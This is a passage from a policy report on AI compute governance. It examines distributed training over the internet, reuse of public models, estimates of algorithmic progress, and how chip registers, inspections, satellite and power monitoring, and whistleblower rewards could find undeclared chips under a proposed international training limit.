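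Prime Intellect's later models are weaker evidence about training from scratch. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model over a global network using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. This suits scattered machines because most of them only have to generate attempts with a fairly recent copy of the model. More than 800 machines took part, according to Epoch AI, but the training started from an existing model, QwQ-32B. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a central cluster.

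### How far training over the internet could scale

DiLoCo uses each chip less efficiently as the number of sites grows. When Douillard and colleagues went from 8 sites to 64, they used eight times as much computation, but perplexity fell only from 15.02 to 14.96. From the results of Charles and colleagues, Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run at 10,000 sites would need six times as many FLOP as a central run to produce an equally good model, so a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to a central run of about 5 × 10^25. This is a long extrapolation from experiments with at most eight copies, and newer methods may reduce the loss. In *SPICE*, Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which each site sends a small part of its parameters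 to a limited number of others, and contacts more of them as the network grows. This limited the loss of quality in their tests.

In December 2025, Epoch AI forecast that internet training networks could grow to 30 to 3,000 times their size at the time. With longer runs, training FLOP would increase 50 to 5,000 times. The lower end is based on the higher estimate of Folding@home's peak speed. A network that fast could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. At the speed Folding@home itself conservatively estimates, it would perform about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the same time. The upper end is based on Bitcoin, whose miners have about $30 billion worth of equipment. Mining machines cannot train AI models, but the same money would buy a data center capable of a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

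When Epoch AI reviewed internet training runs, the computation they used had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. Epoch AI estimated that at those rates internet training would catch up in five and a half years. It saw no insurmountable technical obstacle, but did not expect this to happen this decade because it thought the networks would struggle to attract enough chips. The runs published in 2026 suggest that growth has slowed, since neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B used more computation than the largest run in Epoch AI's review, which used up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

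Open projects have difficulty attracting chips because they need volunteers or paid contributors. A government or company that already owned thousands of undeclared chips at several sites would not have to recruit anyone, and could install faster connections than homes have. The technical results are a better guide to what such an owner could train than Epoch AI's forecast. Big technology companies also have reasons to connect distant sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen data centers, but sites that large would be hard to hide.

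Proposals for training limits have begun to account for this. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that developers could use distributed training to avoid rules aimed at large clusters, and recommends countermeasures including chip tracking and protection against oversized clusters. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if developers become able to train dangerous models across clusters that are each legal, an agreement will need further restrictions, perhaps including a limit on memory.

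### Using models that are already public

An owner with too few chips to train a capable model can download one. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B would take 16 H100s ten years even at the formula's rate, but one H100 can run it. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes, which fits in the chip's memory.

Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, and the memory requirement falls even further because the owner only has to store the parameters. Three RTX 4090s can hold a model with 100 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter, while training it would take 67 of them. DeepSeek-R1 needs at least nine H100s at 8 bits per parameter. The machines can also be in different places. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) presents a system for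 running language models across slow internet connections.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chatbot by training it on another 14.8 billion tokens. This took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 1.3% of the compute used in the original run and below the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold. The chatbot solved 26% of the problems on a competition mathematics test, compared with 11% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B chatbot. At the formula's rate, 16 H100s could do this fine-tuning in under five days. At a fifth of that rate, they would need a little over three weeks.

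More extensive post-training can improve a model considerably. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how large-scale reinforcement learning produced a 106-billion-parameter model that outperformed many larger ones in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The MIRI draft allows 10^23 FLOP of further training, which 16 H100s could complete in 73 days at the formula's rate, or in about a year at a fifth of that rate.

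If an agreement banned models that are already public, inspectors could not recall every copy. Even if they found nearly all undeclared chips, anyone who kept a few could still run and fine-tune the best models made public before the agreement.

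## How better algorithms change what old chips can do

A chip's speed is fixed when it leaves the factory, but the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen year after year. Researchers call this fall algorithmic progress. If an equally good model takes 10^24 FLOP one year and 10^23 FLOP the next, algorithms have improved tenfold. With a gain of g per year, a level of performance that takes F₀ FLOP today will take this many after t years:

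F(t) = F₀ ÷ g^t

Estimates of the gains from better algorithms also include gains from better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that data may account for most of the measured gains, since developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and partly synthetic text. People using undeclared chips can copy published algorithms for free, but they cannot get much of the data that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on.

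### How researchers measure it

The most cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a known formula for a model's prediction error, L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The study also assumes that each parameter and each token counts for more every year, by a constant percentage. Fitting the formula to the data gave those percentages, which together imply that the FLOP needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is about 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), which most writers round to threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites this study for its range of two to six times a year. The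 study covers only pretraining.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of prediction error. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability score for each model, C, and related it to training computation, F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k measures how much a model gains from more computation, and b measures how good the training methods are. Meta trained several sizes of Llama model in each generation with the same recipe, which makes it possible to estimate k. The average over three generations was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the FLOP needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

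The sixfold figure depends heavily on k. Using only Llama 2 gives 4× a year, using only Llama 3.1 gives 20×, and the full range is 1× to 50×. The estimate also depends on the choice of models. It rose to 9× when Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones.

Some estimates are higher still, and *The Closing Window* cites a range of 3× to 60× a year. The top figure comes from a LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which measured how quickly later models matched earlier ones with less computation. A commenter objects that the result depends on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computation, which would make these models easy for later ones to beat.

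All these estimates also rely on outsiders' guesses about how much computation companies used, and the 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, one critic has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. In the Epoch AI article, Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 and 2025 studies, gives a personal best guess of 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

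### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. His colleague Sam McCandlish made a similar point, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), and added that outsiders generally overestimate the computation behind Claude. If they overestimate it more for recent models than for older ones, published estimates of algorithmic progress are too low.

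The disclosure allows a rough check. Some of the Claude models that advanced the state of the art in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than a sixth of the roughly 6 × 10^26 that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, released in 2025. This fits the higher estimates, but Grok 4 may be another model trained with inefficient methods.

Progress may also have sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine figures OpenAI published on how well 13 of its models predict the company's own code. Since early 2026, the models' prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs also reduce this error, so the acceleration is not a direct measure of better algorithms. McCandlish expects AI systems that do algorithmic research to speed up progress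 even if training runs stop growing.

### Whether small runs benefit as much

Most of these estimates assume that an improvement saves the same share of computation in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025) tested this by training small models with old and new methods. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the leading design before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The gap grew with the size of the run. Most of the other improvements they tested saved the same share at every size, and together these cut the computation needed by less than a factor of ten.

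For training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023, the extrapolated total gain from better algorithms since 2012 is 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year. Most of this gain comes from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of data. For runs of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP, the total gain is less than a hundredfold, or at most about 1.5× a year.

Owners of small clusters can still gain from algorithmic progress, because their chips can do much larger runs than 10^16 FLOP, which a single H100 finishes in about ten seconds. In a year, 16 H100s can perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP, almost 40 times the compute of the 2023 runs for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3,360-fold gain. The owner would miss only the improvements that need even larger runs. Nobody outside the companies knows how much those improvements add, and *The Economics of Recursive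 Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measurements at several scales among the data that researchers most need. The 3,360-fold figure is also a long extrapolation, since the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters.

Some of the measured yearly progress also came from using known methods in ever larger runs, which an owner with a fixed number of chips cannot do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP that would have needed 10^26 with the previous year's methods, an apparent gain of 3.3×. At the previous year's budget of 10^25 FLOP, the new methods match what the old ones would do with 2.5 × 10^25, a gain of 2.5×. Davidson expects the real difference to be small because companies probably compare their methods with fairly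 recent ones. Estimates that go back to 2012 are affected more.

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public record of progress in very small training runs. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed accuracy on eight H100s, as fast as they can. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025. By March 2026 it was 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), after 77 records by 36 people, according to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*. In a social media post, Wang (2026) reports a time of 77 seconds in June 2026.

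The record time fell 35-fold in about two years, but it fell 15-fold in the first months, when much of the easy tuning was still to be done. Since January 2025 the gain has been about 1.8× a year. The contest measures time rather than FLOP, so it also rewards software that makes better use of the chips, and some of the tricks may work only for this task. Even the 45-minute run took at most 2 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a 20,000th of what 16 H100s can do in a year.

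Another small case gives a similar rate. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who found that training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 in January 2026. The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites hardware performance per dollar improving about 1.3× a year. If that rate applies here, better methods contributed about 1.9× a year.

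| Estimate | Evidence | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Prediction error of 231 models | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 tests | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| Ho, writing for Epoch AI | Personal best guess, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, runs of 10^22 FLOP | Extrapolation from small experiments | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, runs of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP | Small experiments and published estimates | At most 1.5× |
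| nanoGPT speedrun since January 2025 | Training time on eight H100s | 1.8× |

### A thousandfold gain on 16 H100s

Suppose the owner of 16 H100s, the most the MIRI draft exempts, wants to match a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods, nearly as much as Grok 4 took. The chips can perform 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so the owner needs methods that are a thousand times more efficient. At a yearly gain of g, the wait is

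t = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(g)

The table also shows the wait for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the upper bound for most Claude models of 2026, and the wait if chips run at only a fifth of the formula's rate, as they do in some real projects.

| Yearly gain | State of research | To match 5 × 10^26 FLOP | To match 10^26 FLOP | To match 5 × 10^26 FLOP at a fifth of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6× | Continues | 4 years | 3 years | 5 years |
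| 3× | Continues | 6 years | 5 years | 8 years |
| 1.5× | Restricted | 17 years | 13 years | 21 years |
| 1.1× | Tightly restricted | 72 years | 56 years | 89 years |

After the wait, the training run takes another year. The owner also has to obtain the new methods, and even with them, the model may not fit in the chips' memory.

The rates of 6× and 3× come from years when researchers worked freely and companies kept buying more chips for experiments. Nobody has observed algorithmic progress under an international ban on research, so 1.5× and 1.1× are assumptions. The 1.5× rate is about what Gundlach and colleagues found for the smallest runs while research was unrestricted.

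A limit on chips would itself slow research, because researchers need computation to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

rate of progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45

If an agreement cut the computation for experiments to a hundredth and left the number of researchers unchanged, the rate of progress would fall to about an eighth. A gain of 6× a year would become 1.25×, and the thousandfold gain would take 31 years instead of four. If research labor also fell to a tenth, the gain would be about 1.07× a year. The exponents are rough, but an agreement would probably have to restrict both computation and labor to get near the last row of the table. Gundlach and colleagues also expect a slowdown because the most valuable improvements may look unimpressive in small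 experiments, so researchers without large runs could overlook them.

Some research needs few chips and hardly any people. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents spent two weeks trying to reduce the number of training steps in one version of the speedrun. They made about 10,000 runs and cut the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. This took about 14,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100. Sixteen of these chips could have done the work in about five weeks. The improvement was only 2%, but inspectors who watched only large clusters would not have noticed the work.

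Undeclared chips would also benefit from research done elsewhere. backslashN points out that one proposal, Plan A, would allow developers to publish algorithmic advances, on the assumption that inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. Each advance makes that assumption less likely to hold.

### Learning from existing models

In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it learned from, BERT, and took 3% of the computation to train. Synthetic data, which an existing model writes to train a new one, can have a similar effect.

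This saving doesn't count the computation used to train the larger model. That omission doesn't help an enforcer, because many large models are already public and don't need to be trained again. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their sixfold estimate, so savings from distillation could come on top of it. If distillation saved as much for a modern model as it did for DistilBERT, the owner of 16 H100s would need a 30-fold gain from other methods, rather than a thousandfold one. That would take two years at 6× a year, or eight years at 1.5×.

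Distillation can bring a small model close to the larger one but does not by itself produce abilities that no existing model has. A chip owner could use it to make a smaller version of an existing model, but would still need better methods or more chips to train a more capable one.

### Why a fixed limit loses force

As algorithms improve, an exemption for 16 H100s allows more capable models to be trained every year, even if nobody adds a chip. If algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, then after three years those chips could train a model that would take 432 H100s with today's methods. At 6× a year the figure is about 3,500, and at 1.1× it is about 21.

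Hardware failures would offset this only if algorithms improved very slowly. With an annual loss rate λ, a group of N₀ chips has an effective capacity, measured in today's H100s, of

N₀ · e^(−λt) · g^t

The effective compute of a hidden stock grows whenever ln(g) is larger than λ, where g is the yearly gain from better algorithms and λ is the rate at which chips are lost. Even at a loss rate of 17%, the highest considered for old chips, a gain of 1.19× a year is enough to make up for the failures. If algorithms improve faster than that, a hidden stock could become more dangerous even as it shrinks over decades.

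*The Closing Window* says that as algorithms improve, governments would have to keep lowering the limit on training runs at monitored sites, and small clusters that nobody monitors would start to matter. Anthropic has lowered the threshold it recommends for domestic regulation for a similar reason. IT之家 reports that since June 2026 the company has recommended that rules for large developers apply to models trained with 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, because the higher threshold could miss capable models.

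Governments could lower the number of chips an owner may keep without declaring them, but each reduction would extend the rule to more owners and smaller sites. *The Closing Window* argues that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. An RTX 5090 running for a year at 16-bit precision and 50% utilization performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. To match a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, it would need training methods about 150,000 times more efficient. On computation alone, reaching that point would take seven years if efficiency improved 6× a year, 29 years at 1.5× and 125 years at 1.1×. Memory would probably remain a limit for longer, since the card's 32 gigabytes are enough to train only about two billion parameters by the common method.

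## Registering chips and finding those not declared

Any plan to control chips already sold needs a list of them, with the owner and location of each. No government is known to keep one. Owners would report most of the chips, so the list's value would depend on how well inspectors could find undeclared ones.

### How a register would work

The first entries in a chip registry would come from declarations. The MIRI draft requires anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to report them to their own government. A useful declaration would give the model, serial number and location of every chip, since a total alone is hard to check.

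Officials would then compare the declarations with sellers' records. Scher and colleagues want sales records for the previous few years from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, from startups such as Cerebras, and from server makers such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. The server makers matter because a chip company often sells to them and may not know who ends up with the chip. The comparison is a subtraction:

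unexplained chips = chips sold − chips declared − chips confirmed scrapped − chips legally exempt

Nuclear inspectors do a similar sum for uranium, but their measurements of the material always have some error. Chips have serial numbers, so the sum can in principle be exact, and officials can see which chips are missing and who last bought them. They would also notice at once if two owners declared the same chip, which would prevent double counts like Epoch AI's for Oracle.

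The records will have gaps, especially where small resellers have closed, and foreign records are harder to trust. Scher and colleagues argue that even secret government programs probably bought their chips through channels that leave a trace. This is less reassuring for chips made in China, since foreign inspectors would have to rely on Chinese sales records.

Inspectors would next visit sites and count the chips. After that, the register would have to record resales and breakdowns. The simplest rule for resales is that the seller remains responsible for a chip until the buyer confirms having it.

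Officials who removed chips from the register without seeing the broken hardware could lose track of more computing power in a year than a good search would find. At Titan's average failure rate of about 5% a year, owners of 20 million H100-equivalents would report about a million of them broken in the first year, five times the 200,000 that make up 1% of the stock. At the 0.4% rate seen at Delta, they would report 80,000.

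### What three proposals would track

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory of AI accelerators that starts at the factory. An international group of governments would monitor production lines and track each chip through packaging to its first owner. If any chips went missing on the way, the last company to hold them would be held responsible. The directory would link each chip's permanent ID to its owner, and random inspections would check whether the entries were still correct.

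The proposal does little about chips sold before it starts. Shavit acknowledged in 2023 that buyers already had hundreds of thousands of AI accelerators, that many lacked the security features the plan relies on, and that governments might not be able to locate them. Shavit expected these chips to matter less as new ones got faster. This is plausible if only the largest training runs of the day are a concern, but not if the limit on the size of training runs is fixed.

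In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), written for CNAS, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a narrower register to help the United States enforce its export rules. It would list advanced AI chips shipped abroad, and inspectors would make random visits to check that buyers still had them. Inspectors could find that a cloud company in Singapore has fewer chips than it imported, but the register would leave out China's own chips and those that stay in the United States, which has most of the world's stock.

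The MIRI draft is the only one of the three that starts with the existing stock.

| Proposal | Chips on the register | Main check | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | New AI accelerators, from the factory onward | Random inspection of individual chips | Most chips already sold, gaming GPUs, small purchases by individuals |
| Fist and Grunewald | Advanced AI chips exported from the United States | Random visits to foreign buyers | Chips that stay in the United States, Chinese chips |
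| Scher and colleagues | Any group above 16 H100-equivalents, old or new | Sales records, inspections and intelligence | Groups of 16 H100-equivalents or fewer |

### How many chips inspectors would have to check

Inspectors don't need to see every chip to find out whether a register is badly wrong. If a share m of the registered chips is not where the register puts them, the chance that s random checks turn up at least one missing chip is

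P = 1 − (1 − m)^s

The table applies this to a register of 20 million H100s.

| Missing H100s | Share of the register | Checks needed for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5% | 45 |
| 200,000 | 1% | 230 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 4,600 |
| 32 | 0.00016% | 1.4 million |

A few hundred checks would expose an owner, or a whole country, that had removed 1% of its registered chips. Detecting that 32 H100s were missing, enough to break the MIRI draft's ban within a year, would take more than a million checks. Inspectors could reduce that number by checking one owner at a time. About 70 checks would probably reveal that 32 chips were missing from a company with 1,000, but inspectors would first have to pick the right company.

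Shavit made a similar calculation for a more ambitious system, in which each chip occasionally saves a record of the model it is training. An inspector would match the chip's serial number to the directory, read the saved records and look for signs of tampering. Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and wanted a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. That would take about 232,000 checks a year, or about 232 inspectors doing 1,000 checks each, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employed in 2021.

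The number of inspectors rises as the limit falls. With 20 million H100s and a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the same formula gives about 1.5 million checks and 1,500 inspectors. At 10^27 FLOP, two inspectors could be enough. The formula only covers runs that use at least twice the limit, and it requires logging features that most existing chips don't have. Checking serial numbers alone should be much faster than Shavit's full inspection, so an inspector could probably do more than 1,000 a year.

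Random checks sample from the register, so they cannot find a chip that nobody registered, however many inspectors there are.

### Methods for clusters of different sizes

Scher and colleagues rate 11 ways of finding undeclared clusters, using their own judgment rather than tests. The table shows how useful they expect each method to be to a government searching its own territory, by cluster size in H100-equivalents.

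| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Sales records | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Interviews and informants | Very | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very | Very | Somewhat | – | – |
| Electricity use | Somewhat | Somewhat | – | – | – |
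| Whistleblowers | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Storage and compensation | – | – | Somewhat | Very | Very |
| Watching the black market | – | – | Somewhat | Very | Very |
| Sting operations | – | – | – | Very | Very |
| Tracking by firmware | – | – | – | Somewhat | Somewhat |

For clusters of 16 H100-equivalents, Scher and colleagues still rate four methods "very useful". These are reporting, compensation, black-market monitoring and stings, in which officials pose as buyers or sellers. All four work only if owners come forward or are still trading chips, so they would miss someone who bought two servers years ago and keeps them undeclared. Scher and colleagues rate the other methods that might find that owner only "somewhat useful", which they define as too weak to rely on. They allow two years to register the smallest covered clusters, and none of the methods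 is meant to find a single H100.

The ratings change when one government checks another's declarations. Sales records and whistleblowers are rated very useful for sites of every size, because foreign inspectors have few other ways to learn about small sites. Interviews drop to somewhat useful, and stings are excluded, since no country would welcome foreign agents running them on its soil. Scher and colleagues want governments to start tracking chips before any agreement begins, partly so that each side has its own figures to compare with the other's declaration.

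### What satellites and electricity meters can find

Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents mainly on satellite searches. A site of that size draws about 10 megawatts (MW), and nearly all of it turns into heat that has to be removed from the building. Detection quickly becomes less reliable below that size.

Cooling equipment is the clearest sign of a data center. A 10 MW data center usually has rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are only economical above 5 to 10 MW, but its chips need a building of only about 2,000 square meters. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look.

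At 1,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1 MW, data centers typically use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 H100-equivalents, the facility is about the size of a shipping container, and its air conditioning resembles equipment on 43% of US commercial buildings. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites and photograph a building from the side, but their pictures also show only the exterior, and unlike satellites, aircraft need permission from the country they fly over.

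The 10 MW figure is based on tests of software that Joshua Clymer published in 2025 for recognizing data centers in satellite images. The software found every data center in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four sites are too few to show that small data centers can't be found this way. If the software could detect half of them, it would miss all four about 6% of the time. The perfect score above 10 MW doesn't account for false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one building in 1,000, a survey of a million buildings would produce 1,000 false alarms for inspectors to check.

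Electricity use can also help reveal undeclared chips, because a busy data center draws nearly the same power around the clock, while most businesses use less at night. A utility will notice a customer drawing a steady 10 MW, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency miners have similar loads. US officials have identified 137 mining sites with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 0.1 MW, no more than a medium-sized business with a lot of refrigeration, and the United States has millions of medium-sized commercial customers.

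Combining power data with satellite images can narrow a search further than using either alone, because a site that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusual amount of electricity. But this method depends on utilities handing over their data, so it is weakest in a country that doesn't want inspectors to succeed. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals work only near a site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are of little use for a wide search.

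Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence is thin. The 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis, and they note that intelligence agencies may do better. It also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. They say that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They suggest that the largest hidden cluster could contain at most roughly as many chips as a thorough search of ownership records would leave untraced, which is on the order of a million. Their analysis does not cover legal obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's searches.

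How much this matters depends on the training limit. The 32,000 H100s needed to break a ban at 10^27 FLOP within a year would make a visible site, while the 3,200 needed to break one at 10^26 would probably escape a satellite search. No physical search described in the public literature comes close to finding the 32 H100s that could break the MIRI draft's ban.

### Purchase records and whistleblowers

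Owners are already much easier to trace than buildings. Researchers know who owns roughly three quarters of all accelerators, but Epoch AI's search for individual data centers, which covered only large sites, has located about 15%. Purchase records can close part of this gap for small sites because they don't depend on how the building looks. Four servers with eight H100s each would have cost close to $1 million in 2025, and a purchase of that size would have involved an order, an invoice and a delivery.

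The other source is people who know about a site, including its technicians, electricians, suppliers and researchers, any of whom could report it. Small sites employ fewer people, so this source also weakens as sites get smaller. To illustrate with an invented number, suppose each person who knows about a hidden site has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. A site known to 100 people would have an 87% chance of exposure within a year, and one known to ten people would have an 18% chance. The smaller site's chance would take ten years to reach 87%. Ten people is a realistic number for a training run above the MIRI draft's limit, as Marin's small staff shows.

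Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because governments would sign such an agreement only if many people were already worried about AI. They also suggest that leaders present reporting as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. But public worry and appeals to duty would do little to protect an employee who could go to prison for talking to foreign inspectors.

The United States has come close to paying for such reports. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward people who report violations of US export controls to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under the text the Senate passed, reproduced by Congress.wiki (2026), informants whose information leads to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. They would not have to be US citizens and could report anonymously, although BIS might require a name before paying. BIS would have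 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, open an investigation. Workers dismissed for reporting could sue for reinstatement and double back pay.

Whistleblower awards could be large even for a small site. US law allows fines of up to twice the value of an illegal export. For 32 H100s at 2025 prices, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 million to $1.9 million, so the award could range from about $140,000 to $580,000. But the award depends on the government collecting the fine, which is unlikely if the smuggler is beyond the reach of American courts. Compliance staff and internal auditors, who are among the people most familiar with purchase records, generally qualify only if they have first reported the problem inside the company and waited 120 days.

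The bill has made little progress since the spring. A House committee approved the House version by 43 votes to 1 on April 22, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, and the Senate passed its own by unanimous consent on May 20. Sen. Mark Warner's office said in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) that the sponsors would work with the House to get it to the president. Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* lists no action after May 21 and shows a House vote as the next step. If the House doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. A related bill to require location checks on advanced chips also cleared a House committee, by 42 votes to 0 according to American Compass. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed it.

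Even if the act became law, it would cover only export violations. A company that bought its chips legally in Texas and then failed to declare them under an international agreement would have broken a different rule. Enforcing a register would need a reward for reporting undeclared chips, and probably one that doesn't depend on a fine.

### Canada's long-gun registry

No country has tried to register all its AI chips, but Canada tried to register every rifle and shotgun. Like chips, these guns last for decades and already belonged to buyers when Parliament passed the law in 1995. Owners had until the start of 2003 to register.

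Canada's government had told Parliament that fees would cover all but C$2 million of the cost of its firearms program, but in December 2002 the Auditor General reported that the program would cost more than C$1 billion by 2005. That figure included licensing owners as well as registering guns. Some provinces refused to run the program, many application forms contained errors, and officials kept changing the computer system. Once the system existed, it was fairly cheap to run. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police estimated in 2010 that dropping long guns from it would save only about C$1 million to C$4 million a year.

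Most owners seem to have complied eventually. By 2006 they had registered about 7 million guns of all kinds, or 89% of the roughly 7.9 million estimated by a survey for the government. Critics thought the survey had missed many guns, because owners who distrusted the government had little reason to answer honestly. No one had a reliable count of the country's guns to settle the dispute.

A new Canadian government stopped prosecuting owners of unregistered long guns in 2006, and Parliament abolished the long-gun registry in 2012 and ordered the records destroyed. Quebec later built its own registry, but owners had registered only about a quarter of the province's estimated 1.6 million long guns by the January 2019 deadline. A halt to AI development might have to last for decades, and in that time a single change of government could destroy a chip register that took years to build.

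Canada's gun registry cost about C$140 per gun, or roughly US$100. At that rate, registering 20 million accelerators would cost about $2 billion, but the $100 per chip is less than half a percent of the price of an H100. Registering 111 million gaming GPUs would cost about $11 billion, and many of those cards originally sold for only a few hundred dollars.

Accelerators should be easier to register than Canada's guns in some respects. Canada had to persuade some two million gun owners, most of whom owned only a few guns, while seven companies own more than three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. Chipmakers also know how many chips they shipped, so officials would have the total that Canada lacked. Data centers are also harder to hide than rifles because they need power, cooling and staff.

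In another respect, the comparison with gun registries is too optimistic. A registry that covers 89% of guns is still useful to police because each entry helps with the gun it describes, whereas a limit on training can fail because of the chips missing from the registry. Suppose the seven large companies declared everything and the owners of the other 4.5 million H100-equivalents complied at Canada's rate of 89%. About 500,000 would remain undeclared, or 2.5% of the stock. If inspectors then found 90% of those through sales records and informants, the remaining 50,000 would still be about 1,600 times the number that could break the MIRI draft's ban in a year. They would be much less dangerous if scattered among thousands of owners who had no wish to train a large model.

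### Privacy and commercial secrecy

Companies would dislike a register because it would show how much computing power they have and where. Competitors could use this to guess when a company's next model is due, and a cloud company's customers could use it to bargain over prices. The loss of secrecy would be modest for the biggest companies, since Epoch AI already publishes estimates of their holdings. Smaller owners would lose more, because the public knows least about their chips.

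Governments' more serious objection is that a list of every large cluster would help thieves and saboteurs and could serve as a list of military targets. The MIRI draft adds to this worry because it would let countries disable or destroy AI hardware by force, as a last resort, if they had credible evidence of a violation. A government that expected to be accused might not want to reveal where its chips are.

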